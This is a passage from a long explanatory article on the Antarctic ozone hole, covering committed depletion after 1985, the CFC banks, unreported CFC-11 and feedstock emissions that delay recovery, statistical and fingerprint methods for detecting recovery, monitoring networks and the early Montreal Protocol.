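| 2000 | 263 | 150 | 538 | 328 |
| 2024 | 216 | 94 | 484 | 259 |

By this estimate, 44 percent of the CFC-11 and 54 percent of the CFC-12 in the air in 2024 had been there since before 1985, and people released the rest afterwards. When the two gases are combined and weighted for their effect over Antarctica, the split between the two periods is almost exactly even.

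The ozone hole would still have worsened at first. The air over Antarctica in 1985 had left the ground around 1980, when it held about 295 parts per trillion of CFC-12. Air with nearly 30 percent more CFC-12 was already on its way. Because of mixing, the increase over Antarctica would have been somewhat smaller, and the peak would have come around 1990. For several years, ozone measurements would have made the policy look like a failure.

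A rough estimate is also possible for all the gases together. The air of early 1985 reached Antarctica in about mid-1990. Montzka and colleagues' figures begin in 1992, when EESC was rising by about 120 parts per trillion a year. Extending that rise backwards gives about 3,350 for mid-1990. Methyl chloride and the methyl bromide that remains today, most of it natural, account for about 900 of this. The other 2,450 or so came from industry and other human sources, and would have had to fall by about half, to about 1,250, to bring the total down to 2,150.

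If all the man-made chlorine and bromine had come from CFC-11, it would have taken about 36 years to halve, and if it had all come from CFC-12, about 71. But some came from methyl chloroform and industrial methyl bromide, which would have almost vanished within a couple of decades, and some from carbon tetrachloride, another industrial chemical, which would have declined faster than either CFC. With each gas falling at its own rate, and using approximate amounts for the less common ones, the man-made total would have halved in about 25 years. Allowing for the time the gases take to reach Antarctica, the total there would have returned to its 1980 level between about 2015 and 2020.

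On the actual path, the assessment of 2022 expected ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 value around 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 81 years from 1985 to 2066 then divide roughly as follows:

| Part of the delay | Approximate length | Could anyone have shortened it after 1985? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transport of air to the Antarctic stratosphere | 5 to 6 years | No |
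| Breakdown of gases already in the air | about 25 years | No |
| Effect of emissions after 1985 | about 50 years | In principle, yes |

The boundaries are uncertain by several years. The period in the last line, too, is long because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere. If they lasted only five years, like methyl chloroform, emissions from the late 1980s would no longer matter. Part of the 50 years also comes from leaks from equipment and foams that already existed in 1985, which would have been hard to prevent, and from later production that broke the rules.

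By 1985, the long lifetimes of CFCs had made about three decades of ozone holes unavoidable. Most of the remaining wait for recovery comes from gases that people released after the discovery, because ending production took years and equipment kept leaking. People often attribute the slow recovery only to how long CFCs last, which leaves out the effect of these later emissions.

The result depends on the benchmark. The Antarctic stratosphere already contained considerable industrial chlorine by 1980, so EESC could return to its 1980 level while much of the old CFC remained. With a stricter target, such as the 1960 level, the period of depletion already committed in 1985 would be much longer.

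### What committed depletion means

The ozone recovers each year when the polar vortex breaks down, but the loss starts again the following spring. NOAA reported that the hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October 2026.

Individual chlorine atoms leave the stratosphere within several years, but intact CFCs from the lower atmosphere keep supplying more. Committed depletion is therefore a long series of yearly losses, each depending on how much chlorine has arrived by then and how cold and stable the vortex is. Scientists can predict chlorine levels decades ahead but not the size of the hole in a particular year.

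The shares in the illustration also do not correspond to shares of ozone loss, because the loss is not proportional to the chlorine. Half the chlorine can cause much less than half the loss, or nearly all of it where the loss is saturated and extra chlorine destroys little more ozone.

The loss is reversible, since ozone should return as the chlorine declines. Governments can stop new emissions and collect CFCs that are still inside old equipment, but they cannot speed up the removal of CFCs already in the air, because the gas is too dilute to collect. The atmosphere holds around 10 million tonnes of CFC-12. At the 2024 concentration, a cubic kilometre of air near the ground contains about 2.4 kilograms of it, mixed into roughly 1.2 million tonnes of air.

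As the years pass and emissions fall, further cuts can do less to speed the ozone layer's recovery. *Uncertainty Analysis of Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a 2013 conference abstract, gives a range of recovery dates that reflects uncertainty in the science. Ending all man-made emissions in 2014 would have brought the expected date forward only to about the early end of that range. The late end matched the delay that would follow from an extra release in 2015 with the ozone-destroying power of 7 million tonnes of CFC-11, about twice the total emissions expected from 2014 to 2050.

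## What has added to the delay since CFC production was banned?

The Montreal Protocol required the remaining countries to stop making CFCs by 2010, but the expected recovery date kept getting later. The 2006 international assessment projected that EESC over the middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level in 2049. The 2022 assessment projected a return in 2066, 17 years later.

To find out why, Lickley, Daniel and colleagues recalculated the forecasts of five assessments, changing one assumption at a time (*The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels*, 2024).

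| Reason the date moved | Approximate years |
| --- | --- |
| New formula for EESC | 4½ |
| Larger estimates of CFCs and halons in old products | 4 |
| Revised atmospheric lifetimes | 3½ |
| Underestimated emissions of carbon tetrachloride | 3 |
| Updated measurements of the gases in the air | 1 |
| Remainder, including other gases | 1 |

The new formula did not change the atmosphere, and the revised lifetimes only corrected scientists' understanding of it. About seven of the 17 years come from emissions that earlier assessments had underestimated, including carbon tetrachloride and gases released from old products. In the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, Lickley says that illegal production has played only a minor role.

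### CFCs in old foam and refrigerators

In the 1970s most CFCs reached the air soon after production, because people used them in spray cans and as solvents. Later uses were in products meant to hold the gas in, such as refrigeration equipment, air conditioners and insulating foam. By the 1990s, up to 90 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced was going into such products. The CFCs still inside them are called the bank. The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption but does not prohibit leaks from the bank.

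Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, describe the leakage with two equations:

emissions this year = r × bank + d × production

bank next year = (1 − r) × bank + (1 − d) × production

Here r is the share of the bank that leaks in a year, and d is the share of new production that escapes in the year it is made. Once production stops, only the leak from the bank remains, and it shrinks as the bank does. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) includes a reference case in which r is 3.2 percent a year. At that rate, half the bank leaks out in about 21 years, and the average molecule stays in the bank for about 31 years. It then lasts about another 52 years in the air. CFC-11 that a factory put into foam in 1990 would therefore break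 down, on average, around 2073.

Nobody knows exactly how large the banks are. One method estimates them by subtracting total emissions from total production. The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either causes a large error in the estimate. If true production of CFC-11 was 5 percent higher than reported, the estimated bank in 2011 grows by about 50 percent, and if it was 10 percent higher, the estimate doubles.

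The assumed lifetime matters just as much. If CFC-11 lasts only 45 years in the air, people must have emitted more of it to produce the measured concentration, which leaves less in the bank. Lickley and colleagues calculated that the bank would have been empty by 2010 with a 45-year lifetime, but would still have held nearly a million tonnes with a lifetime averaging about 63 years.

The other method is an inventory. Analysts count the refrigerators, foams and other products, then estimate how much gas each contains and how fast it leaks. An inventory for 2008 put the CFC-11 bank at 1.42 million tonnes, mostly in foams. Inventories produced much larger estimates than the subtraction method, and for years nobody could fully explain why.

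Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods. They began with plausible ranges for production and leak rates, simulated many possible histories of the bank, and gave more weight to those that matched the emissions inferred from air measurements. Their estimates of the banks were slightly larger than those in the inventories. Total CFC-11 production between 1955 and 2016 had probably been about 13 percent higher than assumed in earlier assessments. They also found that a substantial amount remained in the CFC-12 bank, which had been considered exhausted in the 2018 assessment.

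In 2020 the group found that leaks from the bank could explain CFC-12 emissions. A year later, *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) estimated the lifetimes together with the banks and found that the lifetimes were probably shorter than the recommended values. Shorter lifetimes imply higher emissions, and leaks from the banks could no longer explain them all. The unexplained emissions for 2014 to 2016 came to about 23,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11 and 18,000 of CFC-12. Uncertainty about lifetimes can therefore make it hard to tell whether emissions come from old equipment, such as refrigerators, or from illegal production.

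To see how much the banks delay recovery, the 2020 study compared three cases:

| What happens to the banks | Antarctic EESC returns to its 1980 level |
| --- | --- |
| They keep leaking | 2080 |
| Someone destroys them all in 2020 | 2074 |
| Someone had destroyed them all in 2000 | 2067 |

These dates are for chlorine and bromine and leave out changes in air circulation, so they are not directly comparable with the 2066 date for Antarctic ozone itself. The differences between the chlorine and bromine dates are more useful. Destroying the banks in 2000 would have brought the date forward by 13 years, but by 2020 this had fallen to six.

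Most of the remaining opportunity to prevent emissions is in foam. The study's projected emissions imply that after 2020 the banks would release about 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 by the end of the century, but only 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-12. Most of the CFC-12, which was mainly in cooling equipment, had already escaped. The CFC-11 is mainly in foam insulation, which is harder to deal with because it is spread through the walls of buildings, whereas a technician can pump the gas out of a refrigerator.

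Lickley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could destroy the whole bank. Some measures are practical, such as carefully burying old foam in landfills instead of shredding it, because the soil can break down the CFCs. Removing foam from buildings still in use could do the climate more harm than good, because the foam saves energy. But CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and the 2020 banks could add as much warming as about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

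According to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the treaty's Multilateral Fund is helping 127 developing countries to draw up inventories of used or unwanted controlled gases and plans for collecting and disposing of them. The banks will keep leaking until the gases are collected. At 3.2 percent a year, about a fifth of the CFC-11 in the bank at the start of 2020 will have escaped by the end of 2026. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, destroying everything now would save closer to five years than six.

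### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate of about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. Forecasters had expected it to fall 1.5 to 2 times as fast over that period, as production ended and the CFC-11 stored in foam ran down. After 2012 the decline slowed, averaging only 1.0 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

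Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of the atmosphere to estimate the emissions behind these figures. Emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012 to an average of 67,000 between 2014 and 2016. This increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year occurred although countries were reporting almost no production.

A slower decline could also mean that the stratosphere was destroying less CFC-11, so the team looked for other signs of new emissions. Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, so an increase in emissions widens the difference in concentration between the hemispheres. This difference grew by 50 percent for CFC-11 after 2012. Other long-lived gases showed no comparable change, so slower mixing between the hemispheres was unlikely to be the cause.

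More evidence came from Mauna Loa, an observatory in Hawaii that receives air from Asia in autumn. Every autumn since 2009, levels of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial gases emitted in large amounts in eastern Asia, had risen and fallen together there. CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012, so the polluted air that had been reaching Hawaii all along now contained extra CFC-11.

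Montzka and colleagues then tested whether changing winds could explain the data. In simulations with real weather but constant emissions, CFC-11 levels fell faster than they actually had, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow. Winds could not fully explain the data, but they might have made the increase in emissions look up to twice as large as it was.

Old products were an unlikely source, because the share of the bank leaking each year would have had to double over 15 years. If demolishing old buildings had caused the increase, it should have appeared first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. But American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. The team concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 in breach of the treaty. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist who was not involved, called it "rogue production" in an Associated Press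 article (2018).

Measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia but could not identify the factories. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues used stations much closer to the source, in South Korea and Japan, to trace a large part of the increase in emissions to eastern China. A later study, *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, estimates that these emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with an uncertainty of 4,000 tonnes.

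That is about half of the global increase. The rest could have come from regions with no station downwind, whose emissions raise the global total but can't be traced to their source. But if winds had doubled the apparent global increase, the true increase would be about 6,500 tonnes, and eastern China could account for all of it.

The new emissions began around the start of 2013. Montzka and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2017, and *Nature* published it online on 16 May 2018. The second detection lag was therefore a little over five years, compared with six to ten for the ozone hole.

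Some of that wait was unavoidable. One part per trillion of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, so an extra 13,000 tonnes a year slows the decline by about half a part per trillion a year. The rate of decline typically varied by 0.3 parts per trillion from year to year, so one slow year would have proved little. Two or three would have been more convincing, which suggests that the signal could have stood out by about 2015. A strong El Niño then gave scientists another reason to be careful, because this periodic warming of the Pacific also affects the stratosphere. Roughly half the wait was probably spent collecting enough data, and the rest on taking more measurements, ruling out other causes and publishing the results.

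In 2018, Montzka said the damage should be minor if someone found and controlled the source soon, according to a NOAA release republished by Technology Networks. Emissions from eastern China fell between 2017 and 2019. The timing fits a crackdown after the publicity, but it alone cannot show how much of the fall the crackdown caused.

Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the unreported production would delay the return of Antarctic EESC to its 1980 level by about one year, assuming it stopped in 2019. They assumed about a fifth of the new CFC-11 had reached the air and the rest was in new products, which made the bank about 140,000 tonnes larger. If production had continued for another decade, the bank would have leaked up to 49,000 tonnes a year by 2030, compared with 32,000 without it. Stopping the factories prevented most of that increase, but the CFC-11 they had already made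 will leak for decades.

### Leaks from chemical plants

The ban also has a large legal exception that still lets chemical companies produce controlled gases as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. The exception seemed harmless because the process turns the feedstock into something else. Governments assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that companies would use less of it over time.

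Emissions of CFC-113, once a common solvent, were an early sign that the first assumption was wrong. Companies reported making about 131,000 tonnes of it as feedstock in 2014. A leak of 0.5 percent would have been about 700 tonnes, but Lickley and colleagues inferred average emissions of about 7,300 tonnes a year for 2005 to 2015. If all of that came from feedstock, the leak rate was between 5 and 6 percent. The emissions could have been as low as 3,700 tonnes a year or as high as 10,100, but even the low figure is about five times what a 0.5 percent leak would produce.

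Some of these leaks come from making the replacements for CFCs. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* links emissions of CFC-113 and CFC-114 to the manufacture of HFC-134a and HFC-125, two refrigerants that do not themselves destroy ozone.

Carbon tetrachloride has had a larger effect. The 2006 assessment assumed that its emissions would fall from 65,000 tonnes in 2005 to zero by 2015, but in 2020 they were still about 45,000 tonnes. Some of that came from its use as a feedstock, but factories also produce carbon tetrachloride by accident while making other chemicals, and it seeps from contaminated soil and landfills.

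Inventories missed much of the carbon tetrachloride being emitted. For China in 2014, two inventories gave emissions of 5,100 and 7,300 tonnes, while two estimates from air measurements gave 18,200 and 26,500. By 2021 and 2022, carbon tetrachloride from eastern China was destroying about as much ozone as 6,600 tonnes a year of CFC-11 would, close to the extra 7,000 tonnes that had caused alarm a few years earlier.

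*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical feedstock emissions at 3.6 percent of production, about seven times the old assumption of 0.5 percent. Feedstock use also grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*. Demand comes partly from newer refrigerants and fluoropolymers, a family of plastics. If both figures are right, emissions in 2024 were about 19 times what a 0.5 percent leak would have produced at the 2000 level of use.

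Reimann and colleagues projected emissions to 2100 and compared a leak rate of 3.6 percent with one of 0.5 percent. The higher rate delayed ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to 11. Air Quality News reports that this moves recovery from 2066 to about 2073. The delay also depends on future production, and the team expects feedstock use to keep growing.

A fairly small leak can cause a long delay because, unlike a bank, it does not run down while production continues. The 2022 assessment assumed that carbon tetrachloride emissions would stay at 15,000 tonnes a year from 2030. Because the chemical has a lifetime of 30 years, those emissions would eventually keep 450,000 tonnes in the air, or about 16 parts per trillion. Each molecule carries four chlorine atoms, so this could add as much as about 66 parts per trillion of chlorine to the stratosphere.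 Antarctic EESC fell by about 26 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2024, so removing the equivalent of 66 would take two and a half years at that pace. The decline will probably be slower by the 2060s, so removing the same amount would take longer then.

Most of this delay is still avoidable because it depends on future emissions. The leaks also come from chemical plants, which are much easier to find and inspect than foam in millions of walls. Susan Solomon, a co-author, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*.

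### Sources the treaty does not cover

The Montreal Protocol does not control dichloromethane, the solvent that helped to trace the CFC-11 at Mauna Loa. The chemical is short-lived, but some of its chlorine reaches the stratosphere. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* found that Chinese emissions rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. If global emissions stay at their 2019 level, Antarctic recovery could come about five years later than it would with no dichloromethane emissions.

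These five years cannot simply be added to the seven for feedstocks. The five-year estimate is for Antarctica and is measured against a case with no dichloromethane, while the seven-year estimate is for the middle latitudes and is measured against a case with a small feedstock leak. Cutting dichloromethane emissions would also help much sooner than cutting CFC emissions.

Spaceflight may also delay recovery, but by how much is less clear. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade. Reimann and colleagues estimate that feedstocks alone could delay it by up to 11 years, so the combined figure does not show how much the debris would add.

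## How can anyone tell that the ozone hole is recovering?

Chlorine and bromine over Antarctica have been decreasing since the early 2000s. Stephen Montzka of NOAA, cited by the WMO, estimates that by late 2025 they had fallen about a third of the way from their peak to their level before the ozone hole. Ozone should be slowly increasing in response, but the weather changes the hole far more from one spring to the next than a year's fall in chlorine does. To detect a recovery, scientists need either decades of measurements or a way to separate the effect of falling chlorine from that of the weather.

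### Two opposite springs

The last two seasons could hardly have been more different:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Rank | fifth smallest since 1992 | seventh largest in 48 years |
| Estimated extra area if chlorine were still at its level of 2000 | more than 2.6 million km² | about 3.5 million km² |

The average area of the ozone hole grew by about 6.3 million square kilometres, or a third, in one year. Chlorine cannot have caused this growth, because equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), a combined measure of ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine, has been falling over Antarctica by a little under 1 percent a year.

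The polar vortex caused the difference. According to NOAA scientist Amy Butler, the atmospheric waves that normally disturb it were especially weak in August and September 2026. The vortex's strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude farther from the pole than usual, so they enclosed a larger area cold enough for the clouds that release chlorine to form.

The weather favoured ozone in 2024 and 2025. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026), an annual scientific review, links the weak holes of those years to strong atmospheric waves and to winds that carried more ozone towards the pole. Because weather affects the size of the hole each year, neither the small hole of 2025 nor the large hole of 2026 is good evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. A single season cannot confirm a long-term recovery, although WMO's headline in December 2025 was that the small hole had done so.

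The estimates in the last row of the table come from Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team. For 2026 he gave a range of 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres). NOAA's release gives the metric figure as 3.5 million. If that is about right, a quarter of a century of falling chlorine has shrunk the hole by roughly half as much as the weather enlarged it between 2025 and 2026. Nobody can check such an estimate directly, because it concerns a hole that never formed.

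Area is also an incomplete measure. The 2026 hole was wide, but NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) notes that it was not as deep as other large ones. Scientists combine area and depth by calculating the ozone mass deficit, which is the mass of ozone needed to raise the whole hole to 220 DU. A hole of 20 million square kilometres that averages 60 DU below that level has the same deficit as one of 30 million that averages 40 DU below it.

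By mass deficit, too, 2025 was a mild year. The deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes on 29 September, according to WMO (2026), compared with 46.1 million in 2024 and an average peak of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The mass deficit describes a season better than area does, but it also depends on temperature and wind, so a single season's deficit is no more informative about the trend.

### How many years a trend needs

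A standard formula shows why recovery is harder to detect than the original loss. Suppose ozone changes by b DU a year, while weather scatters the yearly values around that line by a typical amount s. After n years, the uncertainty in the measured slope is roughly

uncertainty ≈ 3.5 × s / n^1.5

For about 95 percent confidence that the slope is not zero, it should be at least twice its uncertainty. Solving for n gives

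n ≈ (7 × s / b)^(2/3)

*Analysis of Antarctic ozone trends from 1979 to 2023* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that ozone over Antarctica fell by about 6 Dobson units (DU) a year in September and October before 2000. From 2001 to 2019, September ozone rose by about 1.5 DU a year, a quarter as fast. If we assume that weather scatters the values by 30 DU, the fall becomes detectable after about 11 years and the rise after about 27. With half the scatter, the rise would become detectable after about 17 years.

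Detection can take longer than the formula predicts, because the formula treats each year's weather as independent of the last. But several springs with low ozone can come in a row, as they did from 2020 to 2022.

Scientists can detect recovery sooner by measuring ozone in September, when chemistry affects it more and weather less than in October. The polar vortex usually breaks down after September, and that breakdown had made Farman distrust October readings. Ozone is also still disappearing in September, so the rate of loss depends on the amount of chlorine. By October, the most depleted layers may have almost no ozone left to lose. In 2016, a team that included Susan Solomon reported a sustained recovery in September ozone.

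With less chlorine, ozone also takes longer to drop below 220 DU, so the hole should open later in the season. WMO described the late onset of the 2024 hole as "a robust indication of initial recovery", according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. But WMO's bulletin on the 2025 hole reports a relatively early onset in late August and the fastest loss at the start of September, much earlier than in previous years. That hole still became one of the smallest in decades. The date of onset may still be a useful sign over many years, but it also varies with the weather.

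### What the low years did to the trend

The run of low-ozone years that began in 2020 came just as the recovery was starting to look established. He and colleagues, writing in *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, measured its effect by extending the record from 2019 to 2023:

| Period | Annual average, DU per year | September, DU per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2000 | −2 | about −6 |
| 2001 to 2019 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
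| 2001 to 2023 | −0.4 | about 0 |

Four more years of data erased the September trend and reversed the annual one. This can happen because years at the end of a record have the most influence on its slope. In a simple straight-line fit, four final years averaging 40 DU below an earlier trend of 1.5 DU a year would be enough to flatten the trend.

Ending in 2019 probably had the opposite effect, making the rise from 2001 look steeper than it was, because a sudden warming disturbed the vortex that spring and kept ozone high. Neither 2019 nor 2023 is a neutral end point. The analysis also ends before the mild springs of 2024 and 2025 and the large hole of 2026.

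To account for the weather, He and colleagues used multiple regression, which in outline fits an equation of this form:

ozone = a + b × time + c₁ × circulation + c₂ × El Niño + … + remainder

Here a is a starting value, b is the trend, and each c is the strength of one influence on ozone. Circulation refers to the Brewer–Dobson circulation, the slow flow of stratospheric air from the tropics to the poles. The weather terms had the largest influence. The team then ran a computer model of the atmosphere, which produced more spring ozone when the circulation was stronger and less when it was weaker. He and colleagues conclude that cold air and an abnormal circulation caused the low ozone of 2021 and 2022.

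This makes it unlikely that the flat trend reflects a failure of the treaty. Measured levels of ozone-depleting substances continued to fall through those years, and they do not depend on how cold a particular spring is. But the regression cannot fully separate the influences, because many of the weather terms rise and fall together. A fit with several such terms can match the past well while assigning the changes to the wrong cause.

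Averaging over more years removes the weather's effect only if good and bad years balance out. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 and water vapour from the 2022 eruption of Hunga, an undersea volcano in the South Pacific, disturbed the stratosphere and may have delayed the recovery. Volcanoes erupt at random, but fires and the circulation may change as the climate warms. If so, some of the low ozone is part of a new trend, and ozone could recover more slowly than expected from chlorine levels alone.

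### A fingerprint by month and height

A trend line based on one number per year discards most of what satellites measure. Less chlorine should increase ozone at particular heights and in particular months, and weather is unlikely to produce the whole pattern. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish recovery from weather, with a method that climate scientists developed to identify human influence on temperature.

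Researchers first run a computer model many times with the same history of gases but slightly different starting conditions, so that each run has its own weather. When they average the runs, the weather largely cancels out and the response to the gases remains. The fingerprint is the set of trends in that average, one for each month and height. The differences between individual runs show how large a change the weather can cause on its own.

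Researchers then score the real measurements by how well they match. In a simple version, they multiply the expected trend by the observed trend for each month and height and add up the results:

score = Σ (expected trend × observed trend)

The example below uses invented numbers and a pattern of only three places, all at the same height. The total increase in ozone is the same in both observed cases.

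| Month, at 15 km | Expected trend | Observed, case A | Observed, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| October | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| December | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Score | | 10 | 2 |

Suppose weather alone gives scores that scatter around zero by about 4. Case A's score is then 2.5 times the usual scatter, which weather would rarely produce. Case B's score is only half the usual scatter, so it would be no evidence of recovery, even though just as much ozone had returned.

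Wang and colleagues compared ozone measurements from two satellite instruments with simulations of the region between 66° and 82° south, using many runs of one model and a collection of different models. The satellite data since 2005 matched the pattern expected from falling levels of ozone-depleting substances, and the team considers this robust evidence that Antarctic ozone has begun to recover.

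Wang and colleagues also found that ozone-depleting substances have increased the natural variation in spring ozone. This is probably because temperature matters more when there is plenty of chlorine, so a cold spring destroys much more ozone than a mild one. The gases that caused the hole have therefore made its recovery harder to detect, but the variation should decrease as they disappear.

The result is much stronger evidence than any single season. It is also compatible with the flat September trend that He and colleagues found, because a few cold springs can cancel an increase in the total column without reproducing its pattern by month and height. Its main weakness is that both the fingerprint and the estimate of natural variation come from models. If the models underestimate how much the weather varies over decades, the match will look more significant than it is. Comparing several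 models only reduces this risk, since they may share the same error.

Outside Antarctica, recovery is clearest in the upper stratosphere. Ozone there has increased because chlorine has fallen and because greenhouse gases have cooled the air, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Recovery in the lower stratosphere is less certain, and some studies have found that ozone there has continued to decline since 1998.

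### When ozone should return

The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies remain in place, ozone will return to its 1980 values around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. The 2026 assessment will soon replace these dates. NOAA lists its 55-page Executive Summary as already available, ahead of the full report.

Ozone over most of the world should recover by 2040, even though EESC over the middle latitudes does not return to its 1980 level until about 2066. This is partly because the upper stratosphere is cooling, which lets ozone there increase even with more chlorine than in 1980. Over Antarctica, cold has the opposite effect because it helps the clouds to form.

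All three dates depend on future emissions, and leaks from chemical plants that use controlled gases as raw materials could push them back by several years. The dates also refer to average ozone levels rather than the level in a particular spring. If the yearly values still scatter by 30 DU in the 2060s, even a ten-year average will be uncertain by about 9 DU. Even if ozone over Antarctica returns on schedule, scientists might need most of another decade to be sure.

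### The instruments that measure recovery

Detecting a slow trend also requires instruments that stay accurate for decades. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) gives the required accuracy as about 1 to 3 percent. For a column of 300 DU, an error of 1 percent is 3 DU, which equals six years of increase at the 2001 to 2019 rate. An instrument that drifted by that amount could show a false recovery or hide a real one.

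Satellites cover nearly the whole planet, but they wear out, and their replacements give slightly different readings. Ozone values from the satellites that carried TOMS, for example, differ by 1 to 2 percent. To join such records, scientists compare each satellite's readings with those from Dobson instruments and the newer Brewer instruments on the ground. Without these ground stations, it would be hard to tell a change in ozone from a change of satellite. One of the data sets that He and colleagues used combines readings from 15 satellite instruments, all corrected this way.

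WMO's network has more than 50 Dobson and 85 Brewer instruments in 55 countries, and about 50 sites launch balloons to measure ozone at different heights. Many of the instruments are ageing. Brewers need calibration every two years and Dobsons every five, and voluntary funds often pay for this. A centre in Japan that calibrated instruments and checked data for Asia and the south-west Pacific has closed, which Dulguerov and colleagues call a significant risk to monitoring in those regions. In September 2026 WMO warned that the network of ground stations was shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

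Satellite coverage is also at risk. The magazine The Earth & I lists the planned end of NASA's Aura mission among its concerns for 2026. Aura, in orbit since 2004, carries both instruments that Wang and colleagues used. Newer satellites already map the total amount of ozone above each point, so the yearly figures for the size of the hole should continue. The greater loss would be Aura's microwave instrument, which measures ozone and several chlorine gases at different heights, even in the polar night. The fingerprint method needs measurements by height, and a few more decades of them would show whether the recovery is continuing.

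Ozone monitoring programmes become harder to defend as the hole recovers. If it shrinks as expected, a government looking for savings can use much the same argument that once threatened the measurements at Halley, although the record is most useful when it is long and unbroken.

Different stations monitor the gases, and the problem is that they are in too few places, not that their equipment is old. After the unreported CFC-11 was discovered in 2018, a panel of the treaty's scientists concluded that regional monitoring was not good enough to find the sources of unexpected emissions. In 2021, governments asked for a study of the gaps. They extended it in 2023 to include possible locations and costs, and then began to evaluate sites. EIA, an environmental campaign group, reports that the study covered ten sites.

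The governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, from 2 to 7 November 2026 but did not agree on new stations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, they discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, and how to handle money, data and liability. They accepted that the issue was important but could not settle matters such as operating arrangements for the host countries. Data and liability may have been difficult subjects partly because a station can reveal illegal production in its host country or a neighbour. The governments had less trouble agreeing on money for the treaty's other work, and at the same meeting they approved $695 million for developing countries for 2027 to 2029.

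The missing stations could also help to find unexplained emissions of another gas, HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 does not destroy ozone, but the treaty controls it because it is a powerful greenhouse gas. Based on known sources and the cuts that countries report, emissions in 2023 should have been 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. Measurements in the air implied about 14,200 tonnes, nearly four times the upper figure. The Kigali meeting encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis.

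If someone started making CFCs illegally again in a region that monitoring stations cover poorly, the stations would probably detect the increase in the global total within a few years but might not be able to trace its source.

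## What did the discovery change, and what would a longer delay have cost?

Governments had been arguing about CFCs for ten years when the British paper appeared in May 1985. In 1974, at a side event of an American Chemical Society meeting, Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) describes how consumers then boycotted spray cans, and the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFC propellants. The American ban of 1978 covered most sprays but exempted essential uses such as medical ones.

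Sprays were a sensible place to start because they made up about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976, other propellants already existed, and CFCs from spray cans reach the air almost at once. But most countries did not follow, and growth in other uses offset the reduction. By 1980 production was rising again. Forecasts had also become less alarming. In 1982 the US National Research Council expected a long-term global ozone loss of only 5 to 9 percent.

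In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members promised to cooperate on research and share information, and it gave them a framework for negotiating controls later, but it did not limit any gas. The United Nations Environment Programme had been working to protect the atmosphere since 1975. The British paper came out less than two months after the convention, so the discovery of the hole probably did not influence the agreement.

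### Did the hole bring about the Montreal Protocol?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its first version required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. It also froze consumption of halons, the bromine gases in fire extinguishers, and gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

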